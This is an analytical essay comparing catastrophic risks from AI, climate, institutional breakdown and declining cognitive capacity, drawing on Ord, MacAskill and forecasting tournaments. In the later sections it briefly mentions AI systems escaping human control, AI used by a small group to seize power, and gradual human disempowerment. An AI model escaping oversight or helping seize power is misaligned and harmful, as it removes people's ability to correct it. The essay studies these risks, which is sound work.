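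Weather forecasts have made an unstable climate less dangerous. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer and colleagues, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day a decade, so a six-day forecast becomes as good as a five-day one was ten years earlier. A cyclone killed as many as 500,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. One in 2007 killed 4,234, according to Ubydul Haque and colleagues (2012), who credit warnings, shelters and evacuation for the lower death toll. The forecasts would have saved far fewer people without roads, shelters and officials people trusted.

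The lead added to petrol lowered people's cognitive capacity, but another cheap additive from the same decade appears to have raised it. American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924, because a lack of it causes goitre and can also harm the developing brain. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) estimated that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had lacked iodine most. The exact figure is uncertain because they inferred it from which recruits the army sent to its air force, which required higher test scores.

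Estimates of benefits, like estimates of harm, can be too high. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) concluded that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect, although filtering water still reduced infant deaths. Sanitation clearly saves lives, but it probably saved fewer in that period than Cutler and Miller estimated.

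A list of harmful cases also can't show which features make a technology harmful. Many of the seven spread quickly and changed daily life, but so did vaccines. To find out which features matter, researchers would need to choose technologies without regard to how they turned out. Dividing those technologies into good and bad would be misleading, because printing helped both witch-hunters and scientists, and fertiliser feeds billions of people while polluting rivers.

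### How AI compares with earlier technologies

AI is spreading faster than most earlier technologies. Printing took about 30 years to reach 120 cities, whereas within three years of ChatGPT's release, nearly half of 15-year-old pupils in OECD countries were using chatbots every week to help them learn. AI also keeps changing while people study it. The lead in petrol was the same substance in 1970 as in 1925, so old research remained useful, but an experiment with one chatbot may be of little use for understanding the model that replaces it a year later.

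Makrehchi suggests judging AI by whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or become overwhelmed within months. Adapting within a few years would be unusually quick compared with the older cases. Makrehchi finds history reassuring, arguing that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval into new institutions. But the essay's examples include the Black Death and the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. Epidemics and conquest destroyed whole societies in the Americas, and the institutions that followed mostly belonged to the conquerors.

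AI is also unusually general. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which people use in many ways across the economy, from narrower ones, such as nuclear weapons, which transform one important area. CFCs and leaded petrol were narrow enough to replace. No society is likely to give up AI entirely once most of its industries rely on it, just as none gave up printing. Governments could still deal with particular uses, as they did when they removed lead from petrol while people went on driving.

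Petroleum arguably affected all three conditions before AI did. It has warmed the climate, carried lead into children's blood and, according to some political scientists, helped rulers ignore their citizens. Of the three conditions, AI seems to affect the climate least. Data centres of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. That share is rising, but AI may also help to save energy or improve forecasts.

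AI's possible effects on institutions and cognitive capacity are more closely linked than petroleum's were. The same change could cause both, since an office that hands its decisions to AI may lose the people best able to notice when those decisions are wrong. Lead from petrol, by contrast, did not replace the scientists who measured it. AI could also benefit both institutions and cognitive capacity, by teaching people or helping a small regulator check thousands of documents.

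Control over AI is concentrated in some ways, as CFC production was, and dispersed in others, as early printing was. Makrehchi observes that a few companies dominate the development of AI while its use spreads widely. This concentration should make the most advanced systems easier to regulate, just as having few CFC manufacturers helped the ozone negotiators. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and governments can't recall the copies, just as the Church couldn't collect every pamphlet. Unlike muskets and printing presses, AI agents can also plan and carry out tasks, so regulators may have to control what the systems do as well as what people do with them.

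## Which breakdown would most change estimates of catastrophic risk

None of the technologies in the seven cases has caused a global catastrophe by itself. But damage to institutions, the climate or cognitive capacity could make one more likely, for instance by leaving governments less able to contain a pandemic or settle a dispute between nuclear powers. A breakdown of institutions would probably raise the risk most, because people rely on institutions to protect them from almost every danger. That judgement depends on quantities nobody has measured, and some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe so soon that slow damage of these kinds hardly matters.

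### Risk factors and two ways to measure them

Toby Ord uses *risk factor* for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one directly. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls anything that makes such a catastrophe less likely a security factor. In *Risks from great power conflicts*, Tse (2018) compares war between great powers to tobacco, which contributes to deaths from many diseases. The concept of a risk factor applies equally well to global catastrophes from which people would recover.

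One way to measure a risk factor is to compare a world where a condition has broken down with an otherwise identical world where it is intact:

difference = P(catastrophe if broken) − P(catastrophe if intact)

This measures how dangerous a breakdown would be if it happened. To find out how much it adds to the risk people face today, multiply it by the chance of the breakdown:

added risk = P(breakdown) × difference

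The two measures can rank conditions in opposite orders, as these invented numbers show.

| | Institutions | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if intact | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if broken | 12% | 5% |
| Difference | 10 points | 3 points |
| Chance of breakdown | 10% | 50% |
| Added risk | 1 point | 1.5 points |

Here, a breakdown of institutions would be far more dangerous than a breakdown of the climate, but climate breakdown adds more to the total risk because it is much more likely.

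Ord's own estimates are of added risk. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagined pressing a button that ruled out war between great powers for a century. He guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he put the total at one in six, the threat of such a war would add about one in 60. For climate change he guessed between 0.1% and 1%. If the chance of a great-power war this century were one in three, which is an invented figure, the difference it made would be

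(1/60) / (1/3) = 1/20, or 5 percentage points

The true difference would be smaller, because Ord's button would also remove the mistrust and weapons-building that go on without a war.

Ord notes that the contributions of different risk factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total. For example, if great powers went to war only after their institutions had failed, protecting the institutions would also remove the risk from war. He also worries that people will misuse the concept of a risk factor. Almost everything affects existential risk a little, so anyone can relabel the work they already wanted to do as reducing a risk factor.

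### Prevention, response and resilience

Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain this with three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, as when safety rules keep a dangerous virus inside a laboratory. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, as a quarantine might. Resilience allows some people to survive even a global catastrophe and rebuild. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability is

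p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that resilience fails after that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05.

| Effect of a breakdown | Calculation | Risk | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Raises one failure chance by half | 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
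| Raises all three by half | 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.075 | 0.0034 | about 3.4 |

Raising any one of the failure chances by half raises the risk by half, and halving any one halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend working on whichever is easiest to halve. A large asteroid would do global damage at once, so response could achieve little, and money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food.

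Institutions score highly in this calculation because they contribute to all three defences. Governments inspect laboratories and negotiate arms treaties, run health agencies, and keep grain reserves. Shared judgement also contributes to all three, because people have to recognise a danger, choose a remedy that works, and know how to restart a water plant. Institutions and shared judgement also help against many hazards, unlike a vaccine, which helps against one disease. A stable climate helps mainly with resilience, because survivors need harvests.

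A breakdown can weaken a defence without being a catastrophe itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention regional wars, which can hinder cooperation between countries far from the fighting. They also cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes there that some had to taxi along the runway, and two planes collided.

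But the ranking depends on the assumed size of each effect. A breakdown that affected only resilience would also multiply the risk by 3.4 if it raised *e* from 0.05 to about 0.17. Warming uses up money and attention that governments need for every defence. If it raised each of the three failure chances by 10%, the risk would grow by a third. The formula also treats the defences as separate, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

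### Growth and surveillance

It isn't always clear whether a breakdown raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, lists global economic stagnation among the risk factors, and stagnation probably would leave governments with less money for safety and more reasons for conflict. But it could also delay dangerous inventions. More growth might make a poor world safer but increase the danger in a rich world with powerful laboratories and slow regulators.

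Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2020) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could get the world through its most dangerous period sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1% a year and the dangerous period lasts 100 years. The total risk is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If faster growth shortened the period to 50 years, the total risk would fall to about 4.9%, but only if the danger depends on how much time passes. If it comes from each new invention, faster growth fits the same inventions into fewer years and the total stays at 9.5%. It would rise if regulators had less time to deal with each one. The history of leaded petrol gives some support to both views, since rich countries were among the first to remove the lead, but only after half a century.

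Stronger institutions can be dangerous too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that somebody might eventually invent a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city. He thought civilisation could survive such an invention only with far stronger policing and global governance, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system. A tyranny that nobody could escape would itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

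Bostrom recognised this danger, and his argument is about what would be necessary if such an invention appeared, which may never happen. But the danger means that stronger institutions do not always make a society safer. In 1994 the Rwandan state was strong enough to mobilise people in every village, and it used that strength for genocide. Whether people can correct or remove those in charge matters at least as much as how strong the institutions are.

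### Estimates of the risk

Ord's 2020 estimates covered the following hundred years and included permanent collapse as well as extinction.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources, including others | 1 in 6 |

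He meant these as rough orders of magnitude. The climate figure, for instance, came mainly from the possibility that the models left out something important.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers but said which way each risk had moved. Climate risk was down because emissions were well below the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of CO2, previously 1.5–4.5 °C, to 2.5–4 °C. Nuclear risk was up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, was about to expire (it did in February 2026), and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn.

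Ord thought the picture was mixed for pandemics and AI. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He was encouraged that language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing and were not agents pursuing their own goals. Companies have since built agents from these models, so the second point is now much less reassuring.

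Other experts have given similar totals. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2008 survey in which specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. In a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%.

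In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%.

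By 2025, the institute had answers to enough of the short-term questions to compare the groups' accuracy. The groups had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. People's accuracy on the short-term questions also had no clear connection with how worried they were about the long term. We therefore can't yet use track records to decide which group to believe about extinction.

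More recent figures are no easier to interpret. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, without saying exactly what that would include. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a probability in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that evidence for one step on the way to extinction, such as an AI system escaping control, is not evidence for the steps that would have to follow.

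Cremer and Kemp criticise the whole approach, arguing that the line between a direct risk and a risk factor is arbitrary. Ord classes AI as a direct risk even though nobody has a complete account of how it would kill everyone, so speculative dangers can rank above well-studied ones. They also object that "humanity's potential" has no neutral meaning. Someone who values equality more than technology might not see a lasting return to simpler ways of living as a catastrophe. Economists struggle to forecast growth even a year ahead, so nobody should expect precise forecasts for a century.

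They propose asking instead how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by which routes. This is close to the difference defined above, so their criticism weakens Ord's categories and numbers more than the idea of a risk factor. The point about forecasting applies to both. The estimates help distinguish large risks from small ones, but a choice between two conditions should not depend on whether an estimate is 1% or 2%.

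### Events that would change forecasters' minds

A dramatic event may do little to the average forecast if it is unlikely to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a certain event happened, she would raise this to 19%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 9%. She thinks the event has a 10% chance. On average, learning the answer would move her forecast by

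0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points

The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of reasoning to look for events that would bring the estimates of worried and unworried people closer together. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, long discussions hardly changed either group's view. The participants then searched for questions that would have answers by 2030. Answering one of the best questions was expected to close the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point, so most of the disagreement will probably outlast the decade.

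In a related study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed AI experts to find better forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each question would change their view of whether AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The experts' questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

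The prediction market Manifold lists some of the events involved, including AI causing "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, revenue from deep learning doubling every two years, and the world responding inadequately to an AI catastrophe before 2050. Two of these three concern institutions, which is suggestive, but the panel had only eight people and they were considering only AI.

An event can also change a forecast without changing the risk itself. Fast-growing revenue would be a sign that AI was advancing quickly, whereas an inadequate response to a disaster would itself add to the danger. Ord similarly distinguishes between emissions cuts, which lowered the climate risk, and the narrower estimated range for warming, which only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

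A 2025 study by the same institute comes closer to measuring what institutions contribute. Specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of an epidemic that people caused, deliberately or by accident, and that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if companies also safeguarded their models and governments made suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Later testing suggested that one AI model had already reached the virologists' level. These estimates are opinions, but they imply that these measures could remove almost all of the added risk.

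RAND, an American research organisation, reached a compatible conclusion in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), prepared for the US government. The report covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. RAND judged the last four more likely than the first two to become more dangerous over the next decade. It named the state of global governance and the pace of technological change among a few influences that affect many of these hazards.

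### Nuclear winter

Ord doubts that combinations of disasters add much to the total risk. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he considered a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that made an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely. On his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for such pandemics, this would add

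1/20 × (10 − 1) × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

which is tiny. But he acknowledged that the argument changes if one disaster makes another much more likely. A nuclear war could do exactly that. Two governments that failed to settle a dispute could destroy the climate that farmers everywhere depend on, and it would take weeks rather than centuries.

Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot high into the air. Sunlight would warm the soot, making it rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

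Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve within two years. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot could kill more than 5 billion. For a war between India and Pakistan, the estimates ranged from about 250 million people to more than 2 billion, depending on the number and size of the weapons. These figures assume that countries stop trading food, so they partly measure a second failure of institutions after the war.

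The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the model assumed too little flammable material. A team at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, later found serious cooling only when the cities were dense with fuel. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found large uncertainties at nearly every step, from what the weapons would hit to how societies would cope.

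Reisner's model covered a much smaller war than one between the United States and Russia, so it offers little reassurance about the worst case. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is unlikely even in that case, but says a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 4.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1%.

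### Recovering from a collapse

If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, many times the world's population when farming began. They would also have seeds, books and scrap metal. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill (2022) expects that survivors would probably rebuild an industrial society, though he worries that people have already burned much of the easiest coal to reach. Haydn Belfield (2023) examines the same problem in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*.

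Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open and important question how likely survivors of a collapse are to permanently lose some ability they needed. They could then die out in a later disaster that a more advanced society could have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global collapse has a 10% chance of happening this century. The existential risk from collapse is then 0.1% if survivors have a 1% chance of failing to recover, and 2% if that chance is 20%. Someone who expects recovery will therefore worry most about hazards that could kill everybody, but doubting recovery widens the worry to anything that could cause a collapse.

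Survivors would need a climate in which crops grow reliably and enough people who could read and use the books. Institutions would probably be easier to rebuild, since small groups of people have made rules for themselves many times. But societies need institutions to store food and preserve skills before a collapse. Jehn and colleagues found that self-sufficiency in food, isolation and good government all help a region withstand global disasters. Australia appeared resilient to the widest range of disasters, but even it would need trade, and no region was safe from all of them.

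Even if society rebuilt after a collapse, the future might still go badly. *Great power conflict*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that nobody knows how a recovered society would develop advanced AI, or how careful it would be. It might have learned caution from the disaster, or its governments might trust one another even less.

### Four rival rankings

Those who put climate first can argue that the damage is already under way, affects every country and lasts for centuries. Kemp and colleagues add that warming makes other crises harder to handle. Ord offers some support, because he thinks even ordinary warming might strain governments enough to raise the largest risks by a tenth. Applied to his figures for AI and engineered pandemics, that would add about 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top of his range for climate. But he was only illustrating the calculation, and he guessed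 that great-power war matters more. The evidence that heat can bring down a state is also weak, and a catastrophe caused by warming would probably need governments to fail too.

The breakdown of institutions would arguably change estimates of catastrophic risk the most, because institutions play a role in all three defences and can also protect the climate, as they did through the Montreal Protocol. Ord had expected humanity to unite against an obvious common threat, but during Covid he found that this unity lasted only a few months before people divided along national and political lines. Health agencies also performed poorly, and one explanation he had heard was that they had lost skills during decades of not needing them.

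The comparison is a little unfair, though, because "institutions" covers everything from village courts to the United Nations, and so broad a category will naturally seem important. A failure of communication between nuclear powers might affect the risk to the world far more than the failure of one country's courts, which might hardly affect it. The case for institutions is strongest for the few that control the most dangerous technologies.

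The argument for putting cognitive capacity first is logical but has the least evidence behind it. Supporters could say that no institution can act on a danger nobody has recognised, and that poor judgement makes every decision worse, including decisions about how to repair institutions. People may also not notice that their judgement has declined. But Americans born in the late 1960s lost an estimated 5 to 6 IQ points on average to lead, and their courts and elections kept working. A few capable people can also be enough to raise the alarm, as two chemists did about CFCs. A loss of shared judgement would be more dangerous than a small fall in average ability, because the public and its leaders have to know which experts to believe.

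The last ranking puts direct dangers from AI ahead of all three conditions. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. New weapons, AI systems that escape control, or a small group that uses AI to seize power could then cause a catastrophe long before a slow decline in schools or harvests had its full effect.

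But MacAskill and Moorhouse also give one of the best arguments for caring about institutions. They imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. People can't think ten times faster, and parliaments and regulators usually take years to learn from mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends agreeing on how to share power, and speeding up slow institutions, before AI accelerates events that much. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, the loss of human influence over institutions would itself be a catastrophe, not just a risk factor for one.

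How soon AI becomes dangerous affects which institutions are worth repairing more than it affects whether institutions matter. If the danger is a few years away, rebuilding public trust or improving schools would come too late, and the most useful work would be AI safety research, inspections of AI companies and agreements between the governments that host them. If the danger is decades away or never comes, there is time for slower repairs, and the climate ranks higher because more of the warming will have happened.
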